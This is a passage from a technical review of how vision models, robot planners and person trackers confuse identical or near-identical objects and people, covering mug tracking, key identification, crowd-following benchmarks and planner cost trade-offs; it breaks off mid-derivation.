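The task is difficult partly because each swap acts on the result of the one before. If the user's mug starts on the left, swapping the left and middle positions, then the middle and right, puts it on the right. The same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle, so an agent cannot work out the final position by counting the swaps of each kind.

Liu and Lee studied transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers however long the video is. The problems that such a network can solve in one pass fall within a class called TC⁰. Liu and Lee prove that, for any fixed number of identical objects from five up, deciding whether they have all returned to their original arrangement is as hard as any problem in a larger class, NC¹. Their proof turns any sequence of swaps among five items into a video, so a model that could solve every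 such video could also solve a problem already known to be that hard.

Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task for videos of every length unless it outputs intermediate results. The proof also assumes that the objects' positions can be read from each frame and that their movements satisfy the continuity condition.

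This result does not explain the scores on VET-Bench, which has three objects and five swaps. Liu and Lee claim hardness only for five or more objects and note that smaller numbers may allow shortcuts. With two mugs, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a fixed-depth transformer can in theory compute. The proof matters more for a robot tracking many test tubes through a long procedure than for one tracking two mugs.

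A training experiment comes closer to explaining the failures. Liu and Lee trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 videos of cups, each labelled only with the correct final position. After 60 passes through the videos, it still did no better than guessing. They suggest that the final answer alone gives the model too little to learn from, because no simple feature of the video predicts it.

#### Writing down the path

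Liu and Lee got much better results by making a model write down where the object was throughout the video. They used Molmo2, an open model already trained to track objects. It can list an object's coordinates at half-second intervals when asked to track it. But when asked only where the Queen of Hearts ended up, it gave a one-word answer without tracking the card, and its answers were about as accurate as guessing.

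Fine-tuning Molmo2 on 300 text examples raised its accuracy on VET-Bench to 91%. Each example gave an artificial path followed by an answer that matched the path's last coordinates, and none contained video. One pass through them took three minutes on a single graphics card. The model could already track objects, so the training mainly taught it to use that ability when answering a question. A robot might get the same benefit from a separate program that continuously tracks which mug is the user's.

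The remaining errors usually came from a sudden jump in the written path, where the model had switched to another identical object. If the risk were the same at every swap and the model never returned to the right object by luck, a 91% success rate over five swaps would mean about 98% per swap. At that rate, the model would have lost the object in half of all videos by about the 37th swap. A robot that stays in an office for months could face many more swaps.

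VET-Bench is also easier than a kitchen in that its objects stay visible and apart. In a kitchen, a hand may cover both mugs, or somebody may put them through the dishwasher while the robot is in another room. If the robot then finds two duplicates on the rack and has no other clue, it has a one in two chance of picking the right one, and no later picture will improve those odds. It should therefore record when it lost sight of the mugs as well as where it last saw them.

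### Telling the robot which mug

A user who knows which mug is hers can supply the missing history. If the robot can see both mugs, she can say that hers is the one on the left. Huang and colleagues built a robot system for instructions like this, which identify each of several identical objects by its position, such as "leftmost" or "third from the left".

Their system divides the instruction into steps, one for each object. Before each step, a segmentation network outlines the predicted target. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5, then checks whether the outline on the camera image marks the object described. If not, the system takes a new picture and draws a new outline. A separate control network moves the robot's two arms only after the outline passes this check. The vision-language model then compares the scene with a picture from before the step to check whether the step is complete.

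The researchers tested the system on a real robot with sets of three, four or five blocks or test tubes, running 25 trials for each of the six combinations. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled all the objects in the prescribed order. They report success rates of at least 84% in the main settings. Choosing at random would put three objects in the right order only one time in six, and far less often with more objects. The system had trained only on sets of four, so it had also learned to apply the rule to other numbers of objects.

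Liu and Lee found that models from the same Qwen3.5 family performed near chance on VET-Bench. The contrast makes sense, because a single picture is enough to show which object is leftmost, while following a swap requires several. For the same reason, the check before grasping can catch an outline around the second tube when the instruction asked for the first, but not a swap made before the robot looked, because the wrong tube would then be in the right place. A swap during the movement could also cause trouble, because the system outlines the target only at the start of each burst of movement and does not track it from frame to frame.

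Pointing lets a user indicate an object without describing its position in words. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the user select an object by looking at it through gaze-tracking glasses. The paper tests the system on a humanoid robot, with 50 trials per task, against three systems given the most specific written instruction available. Gaze2Act chose the intended piece of bread in 98% of trials, compared with 28% to 40% for the other systems. It chose the intended fruit in 100%, against 30% to 80% for the others. With cups it reached 92%, slightly below the 96% of RoboGround, the best of the other systems.

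These results may not carry over to perfect duplicates. The glasses and the robot see the scene from different angles, so the system has to find the object the user looked at in the robot's view. An encoder represents each object as an average of its image features, and the system picks the object in the robot's view whose average is most similar to that of the user's object. Two identical mugs would have nearly the same average, so a reflection or a shadow could determine which one the system picks. The features may carry some information about the surroundings, which would help distinguish the mugs. Working out where the user's line of sight meets the table would be more dependable, but that requires knowing how the two cameras are placed, and Zuo and colleagues designed their system to work without such calibration.

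The user can avoid this problem by pointing to the mug on the robot's own camera image. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a written instruction together with a point, a box or a rough path drawn on that image. A point on the left-hand mug selects that mug even if the mug beside it looks identical. The researchers note that a box is less precise because it can include part of a nearby object.

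Ling and colleagues report that a single mark made the robot substantially more successful in ambiguous scenes. But in their large-scale tests of these scenes, the marks came from the simulator, which stores every object's position. The tests therefore show how well the robot uses a correct mark, but not how often people would place one correctly.

None of these three robot systems ranks actions by latent distance, and VET-Bench involves no robot. For a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC, the tray example is therefore an untested prediction based on how the distance works. Such a planner could probably use position too, since it already accepts sub-goal images. A picture of the gripper closed around the mug at A, with the other mug still at B, would show which one to pick up first, as long as the encoder and the camera angle preserved the difference.

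The robot could also ask the user for help, but it can't use a low distance to decide when to ask, because in the tray-only view the distance is zero for both mugs. It would be better to ask when two objects pass the same test, or when the robot has lost sight of the target while a duplicate was nearby. Ling and colleagues rely on the user to notice that the robot needs help, and name automatic triggers as future work.

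A question such as "Do you want the mug on the left, the one on the right, or either?" would also show whether the user has an instance goal or a category goal. Asking every time would annoy people in an office with forty matching mugs, so the robot should ask most readily when a mistake would be serious, as with medicine or laboratory samples.

The user may not know which mug is hers. If a colleague has washed both mugs and put them back in no particular order, the user can't tell them apart any better than the robot can. If she had put a dab of paint on the handle while she still knew which mug was hers, both she and the robot could identify it. Liu and Lee point out that when objects have unique visible marks, tracking them becomes a much easier search for the right mark. The robot would then need only a camera that can capture the paint and an encoder that preserves it.

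## Using another key

Suppose a user shows a robot a photograph of her front-door key. The key is on the hall table with several others of the same make, and the robot picks up the wrong one. Unlike two identical mugs, these keys differ in a way that determines whether the door will open, but the difference may be too small for the robot's camera to show.

No published experiment appears to test whether a robot can choose between similar keys, so this case is a worked example. Two recent robot tests involve keys but offer no choice of key. In a *RoboColosseum* (2026) task, a robot must pick up the only set of keys on a countertop and hang it on a hook. In a *T-Rex* (2026) task, a robot must open a padlock with the only key on the desk.

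### How small the difference is

Many front-door locks contain a metal core that turns inside a fixed housing. Spring-loaded pins, each split in two, cross the boundary between core and housing and stop the core from turning. The cuts in an inserted key lift the pins. If every cut has the right depth, the splits line up with the boundary and the core can turn. One cut of the wrong depth leaves a pin across the boundary, and the door stays locked.

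Lock makers choose these depths from a fixed set. A manual from the manufacturer Kaba describes one system with six depths, 0.021 inches (0.53 millimetres) apart. Another has ten depths 0.32 millimetres apart, but each position uses either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered depths, so if two keys that follow the same pattern differ at a position, they differ by at least 0.64 millimetres.

If a camera has a horizontal field of view θ and takes pictures N pixels wide, then at distance d each pixel covers a width of

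p = 2d · tan(θ/2) / N.

A picture 256 pixels across, taken from half a metre away with a 60-degree field of view, covers about 0.58 metres, or 2.3 millimetres per pixel. Adjacent cut depths in the six-depth system differ by 0.53 millimetres, which is less than a quarter of a pixel. The shallowest and deepest cuts differ by 2.7 millimetres, or little more than one pixel.

A difference in depth smaller than a pixel can still change the image, because a pixel at the edge of the key records a mixture of metal and background, and a deeper cut lets in slightly more background. But other small changes have effects of the same size. If the blade is 20 millimetres long, turning the key by one and a half degrees moves its tip by about as much as one step in depth. A shadow or slight blur could also hide the difference.

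V-JEPA 2's encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. When the camera is half a metre from the key, a patch spans 36 millimetres, more than the length of a typical key blade. All the cuts may fall within one patch, which supplies only 0.4% of the terms in the calculated distance to the goal image. The encoder could still learn to record the cuts, but its training does little to encourage this, as with the chip in a mug's rim.

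A robot searching a building for keys may not notice them at all. The simulated camera in the benchmark of personal belongings by Barsellotti and colleagues is 360 pixels wide with a 42-degree field of view, so at three metres each pixel covers 6.4 millimetres. Each DINOv2 patch spans about 6 centimetres, so a small bunch of keys can fit inside one. When the target was a set of keys, the DINOv2 agent registered a match in only 2.9% of searches, and none of the matching images showed keys. In 8.8% of searches it ended near another set of keys, presumably by accident, as with the watches. The researchers note that even a person can find it hard to spot keys in these images, and that the simulator degrades fine detail. These results show how hard keys are to detect, but not whether the agent could have told one key from another.

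### Looking more closely

A closer view or a higher-resolution camera makes each pixel cover less of the key. The table applies the formula to several cameras with a 60-degree field of view.

| Picture width | Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Size of a 0.53 mm step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 50 cm | 2.26 mm | 0.24 pixels |
| 384 pixels | 50 cm | 1.50 mm | 0.35 pixels |
| 256 pixels | 10 cm | 0.45 mm | 1.2 pixels |
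| 256 pixels | 4 cm | 0.18 mm | 3.0 pixels |
| 3,250 pixels | 50 cm | 0.18 mm | 3.0 pixels |

For the step to span three pixels, a 256-pixel camera has to come within 4 centimetres of the key. Many cameras cannot focus at that range, and the gripper may block the view. The robot would also have to repeat the inspection for each key on the table.

A sharper camera doesn't have to be moved, but it gives the encoder much more to process. A picture 3,250 pixels wide contains about 160 times as many patches as one 256 pixels wide. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, which normally compares every patch with every other, so the computation for these comparisons would grow about 26,000-fold. When Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on sharper video, they raised the resolution only from 256 to 384 pixels.

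Encoding only a small square cropped around the key would take much less computation. But the crop would leave out the arm and the door, so the planner could not use it to steer. The robot would need one comparison to identify the key and another to guide its movements. The user's photograph would also have to show the key's cuts as clearly as the crop does, and from a similar angle.

### Three pictures of the same errand

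The robot's designers could ask the user for a picture of a later stage instead of better pictures of the key. The picture might show the key in the robot's hand, the key in the lock, or the door open. The next table shows which of these pictures the robot could match in different situations, assuming the keys look the same on camera.

| What the robot uses | Key in the hand | Key in the lock | Door open |
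|---|---|---|---|
| The right key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A similar key that does not go in | Yes | No | No |
| A similar key that goes in but does not turn | Yes | Yes | No |
| A different key that works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No key, because the door was unlocked | No | No | Yes |

Some wrong keys never reach the pins. *Key systems Security from A to Z*, a glossary by the lock maker ABUS, explains that the keyway has a shaped cross-section that keeps out keys with a different profile. A key with the right profile but the wrong cuts goes in, so it matches the picture of a key in the lock. It normally fails to match the picture of the open door, because the door stays shut. The two keys may differ by only half a millimetre, but any of the cameras above can see whether the door is open.

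*T-Rex* gives a robot 0.2 points for grasping the key, 0.1 for grasping the padlock, 0.4 for inserting the key and 0.3 for turning it and opening the lock, for a total of 1. If the researchers added a similar key that went in but did not turn, a robot could use this wrong key and still score 0.7.

The picture of the open door helps only after the robot has tried a key. It does not help the planner choose the right key at the first attempt, because if two keys have nearly the same embedding, the world model will predict nearly the same result for both. If the robot tries a key and the door stays shut, the distance to the goal remains high, and the robot does not count the task as complete. If its goal had been the picture of the key in the hand, it would have stopped at the hall table.

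A planner can rule out a key in advance if it has a description of the lock. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write formal descriptions of planning problems, includes a problem that assigns a shape to every key and lock. The planner can unlock a lock only with a key of the same shape, so it can avoid picking up keys that won't fit. In a real hallway, someone would have to supply the shapes of the keys and locks.

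A picture of the open door is also a poor guide for a planner that looks only one action ahead, so the user could provide all three pictures as successive sub-goals, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place trials. The pictures of the key would guide the arm, and comparing the result with the picture of the door would reveal whether the robot had chosen the wrong key. But V-JEPA 2-AC switches sub-goals after a set number of steps, so it would go on to the next picture even if the key had not turned. A robot would need to check that the door had opened and be able to go back for another key if it had not.

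### Trying the keys

Trying a key gives the robot information that its camera cannot. The robot in *DoorBot* (2025) does something similar with door handles. After releasing the latch, it pulls back slightly and uses the resistance to work out whether the door opens by pushing or pulling.

The European standard for lock cylinders suggests rough limits on the torque a robot should apply to a key. According to ABUS, the standard tests a key's strength by applying 2.5 newton-metres for five seconds while the lock is blocked. Afterwards, the key must still work the lock with no more than 1.5 newton-metres. A robot could suspect a wrong key if it met more than 1.5 newton-metres of resistance, and stop well before 2.5 to avoid damage. With a stiff old lock, this rule might make it reject the right key.

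The robot also has to remember which keys have failed. The planner described earlier uses only the current image and the state of the arm. Once the robot puts a wrong key back on the table, the scene looks as it did before, and the planner may well choose the same key again. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) addresses this in a text game where a language-model agent has to open 5 boxes with 13 keys in as few attempts as possible. The agent's instructions list the combinations it has already tried and their outcomes. Those keys have different colours, numbers or shapes, so the list can refer to each by name. A robot with lookalike keys would have to track them individually or put each failed key in a separate pile.

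With ten keys, one of which works, a robot that never retries a failed key needs 5.5 attempts on average. If it chose at random from all ten each time, it would need an average of ten. If trying a key took 18 actions and each action took 16 seconds to plan, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place task, each key would take almost five minutes and the average search about 26 minutes, even if the robot never fumbled a key.

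Trying another key can also do harm that the robot cannot undo. ABUS describes locks that come with two sets of keys, so that an owner who loses a key from the first set can disable that set. Turning a key from the second set full circle stops every key in the first set from working. A robot that tried a spare key from a drawer could open the door and lock out the rest of the household.

### When an open door is the wrong evidence

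A picture of a later result can rule out a substitute if the result depends on something the substitute lacks. For example, if a charged battery and a flat one look alike, a picture of a lit torch would rule out the flat one, because only the charged one can light the torch. This does not help with two identical mugs, because both hold tea equally well.

The door may also open without the key, because it is already unlocked or somebody inside opens it. A picture of the open door with a key in its lock doesn't rule out these cases, since a robot could walk through an unlocked door and then push a wrong key into the lock. A picture of the key partly turned is better evidence because a key with the wrong cuts will not normally turn.

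In a corridor of identical doors, the robot may open the wrong one. Its user's key will not normally work in a neighbour's lock, but the robot could still enter if the neighbour has left the door unlocked. The robot in *The Amazing Race TM* (2020) finds a numbered door by driving up to doors and reading their tags. To save time, it uses the first number it reads to work out which side of the corridor the right door is on and how far along it should be. If that fails, it goes back to the start and inspects every door. A household robot could also check the number before trying a key, though it would have to make a detour to read it.

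More than one key may open a door, sometimes by design. ABUS gives the example of a block of flats where each resident's key opens their own flat as well as shared doors such as the front entrance. If the user supplies a picture of the open front entrance, a robot carrying a neighbour's key can match the picture but can't open the user's flat. A picture of the user's own flat door open would rule out the neighbour's key.

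Two unrelated locks can also accept the same key by coincidence. Union's *EN 1303*, a lock maker's guide to the European standard, gives the minimum number of different keys that a lock design must allow, from 100 in the lowest grade to 100,000 in the highest. If a design has 100 equally common key patterns, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten unrelated keys of that design will open the user's door. With 100,000 patterns, the chance falls to 0.01%.

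Simple padlocks may have few patterns too. In *Why the same key can open different padlocks?*, Akbar and Abdullah (2020) report finding one key that opened padlocks of two different brands. To estimate how often this might happen, they modelled a key as a bar with up to four notches of equal depth, whose widths and positions could vary. For a 15-millimetre bar, they counted about 3,000 different keys if every notch and every ridge between notches had to be at least 3 millimetres wide, and about 22,000 if the minimum was 2 millimetres.

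They count some keys more than once, because moving the second notch along the bar also widens the ridge before it, and they add both changes to the total. For a bar four units long with two notches, their formula gives nine keys, but only five exist. Under the same assumptions, counting each pattern once gives about 300 keys instead of 3,000, and 1,300 instead of 22,000. Coincidences would then be much more common than they estimated, though real padlocks may also vary in notch depth and key profile.

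If the user only wants to get in, any key that opens her door will do. This is a category goal, and a picture of the open door expresses it better than a picture of her key. But she may want her own key back, perhaps because she is moving out and has to return the one with a particular serial number. An open door is then no evidence that the robot has the right key, so she needs a way to identify the key itself. ABUS lists coloured plastic caps that fit over the head of a key to identify it. A cap 25 millimetres wide would span 11 pixels from half a metre away, so the robot could recognise her key by its colour even with the 256-pixel camera.

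## Approaching or following a similar-looking person

A robot that carries its owner's shopping through a market has to keep recognizing her in the crowd, even when she passes behind other people, turns round or takes off her coat. If it follows a stranger in a similar coat, it makes the same kind of error as the robot that fetched a colleague's mug, except that the lookalike is now a person, who may not want to be followed.

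Researchers call it an identity switch when a tracker moves from its target to another person. None of the person-following systems described below plans by latent distance, but several compare embeddings and apply a threshold. The same two conditions for lookalike substitution therefore apply: a person passes the test and is not the target.

### From a first view to a template

An appearance template is the robot's stored record of what the target looks like. It may be the embedding of a single picture, such as the robot's first view of its owner, or a summary of several. The robot computes the distance in appearance between the template and each person in view. It takes the closest match as the target if that distance is below a threshold, and otherwise treats the target as absent.

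Rollo (2026), in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, describes a system of this kind, CARPE-ID. One network finds the people in the camera image and roughly tracks each from frame to frame. Another turns each person's appearance into a list of numbers x. The template consists of a mean μ and a spread σ for these numbers, so it records the target's usual appearance and how much it varies.

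A common distance of this type divides each difference by the spread:

d(x) = √( Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ).

Suppose the owner is described by only two numbers, with means 4 and 7 and spreads 0.5 and 2. She now measures (4.5, 9), and a stranger measures (5.5, 7). The stranger is closer to the owner's means by ordinary distance, at 1.5 against 2.1. Dividing each difference by its spread puts the owner at 1.4 and the stranger at 3, because the owner's second number normally varies much more than her first. A threshold of 2 on this scaled distance would accept her and reject the stranger.

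After each accepted match, CARPE-ID updates the template and the threshold so that it can adapt when the light changes or the target turns. But updating can also make a brief mistake last. A simple moving average replaces μ with (1 − w)μ + wx. If w is 0.1 and the tracker accepts a stranger for ten frames in a row, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original mean remains, and the stranger may then match the template better than the owner does. CARPE-ID slows its updates when the distance jumps, which should help against a stranger who looks different, but a close lookalike may cause no jump.

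### Why people are harder than mugs

Over a few minutes, clothing is often the best evidence of who somebody is. It covers most of the body, differs between people and is visible from behind, where a following robot usually is. Faces are much smaller. *TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses footage from a panoramic camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a full circle. At three metres, each pixel covers about a centimetre, so a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 15 pixels even when it is turned towards the camera.

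Unlike a mug's glaze, a person's clothes change from week to week. If the owner gives the robot last week's photograph of herself in a red jacket, a stranger in a red jacket may match it better than she does in today's grey one. She can also look quite different from the front and from behind, especially in an open coat over a bright shirt. In hospitals and factories, uniforms make people look much more alike, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings include no such places.

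### Six minutes in a crowd

TPT-Bench tests whether a tracker can follow one person for several minutes. To make the recordings, one student pushed a cart carrying cameras behind another through canteens, markets, metro stations and similar places, often at the busiest times of day. The 48 recordings average 6.6 minutes each and total 5.3 hours. The tracker receives a box around the target in the first frame and must find the target in later frames or report that nobody matches.

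In an average recording, the target disappears 45 times, usually for less than six seconds, and is out of sight for a total of 65 seconds. On average, nearly ten other people are in view while the target is gone. In an older collection of 11 recordings made for the same purpose, the target disappeared only four times in total.

Ye and colleagues measured precision, the share of a tracker's boxes that fit the target, and recall, the share of the target's appearances that it boxed correctly. The F-score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured each tracker's recall after raising its confidence threshold until it made no false matches. The table gives both results for four methods. KPR is a network trained to recognise people who are partly hidden.

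| Method | F-score | Recall with no false match |
|---|---|---|
| Siam-RCNN, a tracker for any kind of object | 40.1 | 7.7% |
| Nearest embedding, with KPR | 54.6 | 6.4% |
| CARPE-ID, with KPR | 55.3 | 9.8% |
| RPF-ReID, with KPR | 66.1 | 16.3% |

RPF-ReID did best of all the methods tested, with an F-score of 99.1 on the older recordings. CARPE-ID's template describes only the target, whereas RPF-ReID trains a small classifier on pictures of both the target and the people nearby as it follows. The researchers attribute its lead to this training. Their explanation is plausible, because if everyone in a corridor wears a dark coat, the classifier can learn to give dark coats little weight.

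None of these scores is a count of identity switches, because a tracker also loses points when it misses the target's return or draws a poorly fitting box around her. The recall figures in the last column are especially strict, because a single confident error can raise the threshold for every other prediction. They do not mean that RPF-ReID tracked the wrong person 84% of the time.

In one recording, RPF-ReID had seen the target mostly from behind and failed to recognise her from the front, although a front view had appeared earlier. In another, the target was absent and a bystander received a confidence score of 0.57, about as high as the target's when she came back. A threshold low enough to recognise her there would also have accepted the bystander, which is the same trade-off as in the building searches.

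Recovery is also easier in the recordings than it would be on a robot. Whatever the tracker does, the student with the cart keeps following the right person, who soon comes back into view. A robot that had followed the bystander might be in another aisle by then.

### Following simulated people

*TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents EVT-Bench, a benchmark in which the tracker steers the robot. It was built from scans of real buildings and 100 simulated people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it to test their own system, also called TrackVLA, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a path for the robot. The targets are described in words, so the results show how well the system copes with lookalikes but not how well it would match a photograph.

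The benchmark has three tests of 1,405 episodes each, in buildings and with people that did not appear in training:

- In single-target tracking, the instruction is simple, such as "Follow the man", and there is nobody else to confuse him with.
- In distracted tracking, other people are present and the instruction describes the target in detail, for example as a light-skinned man in a black suit with a white belt.
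- In ambiguity tracking, the other people look identical to the target, and the instruction is deliberately vague, such as "Follow the first person you see".

An episode ends when the target reaches a set destination or the robot collides with the target. It succeeds if the robot is then facing the target from one to three metres away. TrackVLA succeeded in 85.1% of single-target episodes, 57.6% of distracted ones and 50.2% of ambiguous ones.

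The drop includes collisions with the correct person, which are not substitutions. TrackVLA collided with the target in 1.7% of single-target episodes, 5.8% of distracted ones and 17.1% of ambiguous ones. Failures for other reasons made up 13% of single-target episodes, 37% of distracted ones and 33% of ambiguous ones. The robot probably followed the wrong person in some of these, but it may have lost sight of the target in others, because the designers made the other people's paths cross the target's as often as possible.

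Wang and colleagues also tested TrackVLA in an older simulator, Gym-UnrealCV, where the same places can be compared with and without identical people. Adding two lookalikes to a car park reduced success from 100% to 90%, and adding four to a city street reduced it from 100% to 92%. These drops are much smaller, but the test is more lenient. The robot only has to keep the target within 7.5 metres and inside a 90-degree view, so it could follow a lookalike and still pass if the target stayed nearby.

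#### Lost targets and wrong targets

In *TRACE* (October 2026), Lyu, Cao and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of failures. They built a smaller tracker on the same principles and recorded how its distracted episodes ended. Of 1,380 episodes, 814 were unsuccessful. In 358 of these, the robot followed the target for a while, then fell too far behind and never recovered. In 172 it was too far away and never caught up, and in 116 it collided while following. Only 86 failures, or 6% of all episodes, were in the category that includes both identity switches and targets lost behind an obstacle.

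Lyu and colleagues conclude that their tracker mostly fails by losing the target early, not by following the wrong person. The evidence only partly supports this. A robot that follows a stranger also ends up too far from its target, so the larger failure categories may include some switches to the wrong person. The researchers warn that their method cannot give an absolute switch rate.

They also found a bug in the program that Wang and colleagues released for scoring EVT-Bench. It did not fully reset between episodes, so a tracker could start with images and a planned path left over from the previous one. Fixing this shifted scores on the distracted and ambiguity tests by several points. They did not have TrackVLA's trained model, so its corrected scores are unknown.

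The table compares TrackVLA with its direct successor, *TrackVLA++* (2025), and with the tracker from October 2026. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the collision rate, in per cent.

| System | Single target | Distracted | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one camera | 85.1 / 1.7 | 57.6 / 5.8 | 50.2 / 17.1 |
| *TrackVLA++*, one camera | 86.0 / 2.1 | 66.5 / 4.7 | 51.2 / 15.9 |
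| *TrackVLA++*, four cameras | 90.9 / 1.5 | 74.0 / 3.5 | 55.9 / 15.1 |
| Lyu and colleagues, corrected scoring | 87.5 / 3.9 | 46.0 / 9.8 | 64.4 / 8.1 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its scoring differs. When Lyu and colleagues tested one unchanged tracker repeatedly, its success rate varied by up to 2.7 points, so small gaps between rows mean little.

Their tracker did better when the other people were identical to the target than when they looked different. The start of each episode may explain this. The robot starts near the target and roughly facing her, so "the first person you see" is often the person straight ahead. In the distracted test, the robot must work out from a description whom to follow, so a failure may come from misreading the description at the start rather than from switching to another person later.

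### Motion, memory and an empty view

While the target stays in view, a tracker can follow her by continuity, as with the identical cups. At 30 frames per second, the match is certain if people walking at 1.5 metres per second are at least 10 centimetres apart. But the average disappearance in TPT-Bench lasts about 1.4 seconds, long enough for her to walk more than two metres. The required separation is twice the distance she could walk, so it grows to 4.3 metres, and people in a canteen at lunchtime are closer together than that.

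A tracker can use both motion and appearance to compensate when one of them is unreliable. If the target turns or takes off a coat, continuity of motion can keep the tracker on the right person while the template updates to the new appearance. When the target returns from behind a pillar, the tracker has to rely mostly on the template.

TrackVLA gets motion information from a history of 32 frames, or about three seconds at the speed it runs on a real robot. It reduces each past frame to a two-by-two grid, which keeps little fine detail but may still show roughly where people were. When Wang and colleagues removed the history, success on the distracted test fell from 57.6% to 29.9%. Collisions rose by only about one percentage point, so nearly all the extra failures were lost or wrong targets. Doubling the history to 64 frames did not improve performance.

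A three-second history has an obvious limit. If the target is hidden for four seconds, none of the stored frames shows her, and the network cannot tell from them who was "the first person" it saw. *TrackVLA++* adds a longer memory, a stored embedding M of the target that the system updates by

M ← (1 − w)M + wf, with w = C / (C̄ + C).

Here f is the embedding of the place where the system has just located the target, C is its confidence in that location, and C̄ is its average confidence up to then. The system can also output "invalid", meaning that the target is hidden or out of view. That sets C to zero, so w is also zero and the memory doesn't change.

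The "invalid" output matters because a tracker that must always pick somebody will pick a bystander whenever the target is absent, which is about a sixth of the time in TPT-Bench. STARK, one of the general trackers tested there, was trained in a separate stage to judge whether its target was present. It reached an F-score of 39.2, compared with 10.6 to 30.3 for the other trackers designed for short videos, and Ye and colleagues attribute its lead to that training. Yet its recall was only 0.9% when no false matches were allowed, so it still gave some wrong matches high confidence.

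The memory in *TrackVLA++* has a similar weakness. C measures confidence in the target's position, and it may be high when the system has located a lookalike, in which case the formula offers little protection. Even an observation of average confidence gets a weight of one half, so three such observations of a stranger leave one eighth of the original memory.

A long absence makes this worse. Suppose confidence was 0.9 for 30 steps, then zero for 30 steps while the target was hidden. The average falls to 0.45, so the next sighting with a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of two thirds. The memory is easiest to overwrite just after an absence, when a wrong match is most likely. This follows from the published formula, not from a measured failure.

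With one camera, the new system raised success on the distracted test from 57.6% to 66.5%. Its underlying navigation model already reached 61.4%, so the memory and the other additions account for at most about 5 points of the gain. On the ambiguity test, where the other people look identical to the target, success rose by one point, which is within the variation Lyu and colleagues saw between repeated tests. Using four cameras raised success on both tests, presumably because the target left the robot's view less often.

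### What a wrong match costs

Neither benchmark can document harm from an identity switch, because TPT-Bench replays recorded video and EVT-Bench uses simulated people. But following the right person matters in real applications. Ye and colleagues cite ROREAS, a robot coach that researchers tested with stroke patients during walking exercises in a clinic. If such a robot starts following a stranger, the patient loses the coach in the middle of an exercise.

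In simulation, Lyu and colleagues gave their tracker extra training that rewarded it for staying with the target, but left the parts that recognise people unchanged. On the distracted test, success rose from 41.4% to 44.0% and collisions with the target rose from 11.0% to 13.8%. Some robots that would previously have lost the target now ran into her. Because recognition was unchanged, a robot that had picked the wrong person would presumably follow that person for longer too.

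To reduce the collisions, they added a small network that estimates the risk at each step. One of its inputs is the gap between the best and second-best candidates for the target. When the risk is high, the robot cuts its forward speed to a quarter but keeps turning to face the person. Collisions fell to 9.8%, and success rose to 46.0%. But the simulator had given the network every person's position and identity. When the researchers used an ordinary person detector instead, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. A real robot would need reliable information about who is who to slow down at the right moments.

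Someone followed by mistake has not agreed to be followed. Ye and colleagues obtained consent from the students they followed, but their cameras also recorded passers-by. Lyu and colleagues warn that a more persistent tracker is also better at following someone who does not wish to be followed. They add that recognition errors may be more common for some groups of people, but they did not test this.

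## When the lookalike is the cheapest way to satisfy the goal

A lookalike that could pass an agent's test does no harm if the agent finds the target first or gives it a better score. How often substitution happens therefore depends on the encoder, how far away the objects are, the order in which the agent comes across them and how many it considers.

### A closer match or a shorter trip

Suppose a planner minimises the latent distance D plus a charge c for every metre travelled. The target is L_t metres away and would leave a latent distance of D_t, while the lookalike is L_x metres away and would leave D_x. The planner takes the lookalike if D_x + cL_x is less than D_t + cL_t, which is the same as

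c(L_t − L_x) > D_x − D_t.

The left side is the penalty for the extra travel to the target, and the right side is how much worse the lookalike matches the goal image. Suppose the target is 6 metres away and its distance from the goal image is 0, while the lookalike is 2 metres away and its distance from the goal image is 0.10. If c, the penalty per metre, is 0.05, the totals are 0.30 for the target and 0.20 for the lookalike, so the robot brings the wrong mug even though its encoder distinguished the two. It would fetch the right one only if c were below 0.025.

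If the lookalike is an identical duplicate seen under the same conditions, the right side is zero, so the planner picks whichever object takes less travel to reach. The right side can also be negative. If the target's handle points away from the camera and this raises the target's distance from the goal image to 0.15, the lookalike matches better by 0.05, and the planner would take it even if it were almost a metre farther away than the target.

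Many published planners, such as the one that Hara and Suzuki describe, have no travel penalty, so c is zero. But a planner that looks only a short way ahead can behave as if it had one. Suppose the robot considers routes of up to 3 metres, and the latent distance stays at 0.50 until it is within a metre of a matching object. No route it considers gets close enough to the target to lower the distance, but going to the lookalike lowers it to 0.10. Once the robot reaches the lookalike, it stays there. If the target is in the opposite direction, it is now 8 metres away, and every 3-metre route towards it leads to a worse match than standing still.

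In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured the effect of a short planning horizon in 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead, but expert demonstrations took 16 to 53 steps. To rule out prediction and encoding errors, they used the simulator as the world model and scored each outcome by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty.

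With a learned world model and distant goals, an agent that replanned from new observations succeeded in 30% of episodes. Planning as far ahead as the goal raised this to 47%, and using nearby sub-goals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%. Sub-goals might also help against lookalikes, because a robot given a picture of the corridor that leads to the right room wouldn't match it by stopping at the wrong mug.

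### Stopping at the first match

The agents that search buildings usually stop at the first object that passes their test, so the order in which they find objects can determine which one they choose.

Suppose a building contains the target and n lookalikes, and the agent comes to them in random order. It wrongly accepts each lookalike with probability p and always recognises the target. The target is equally likely to come first, second or in any later place. If k lookalikes come before it, the agent reaches it only by rejecting all of them, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over k from 0 to n gives

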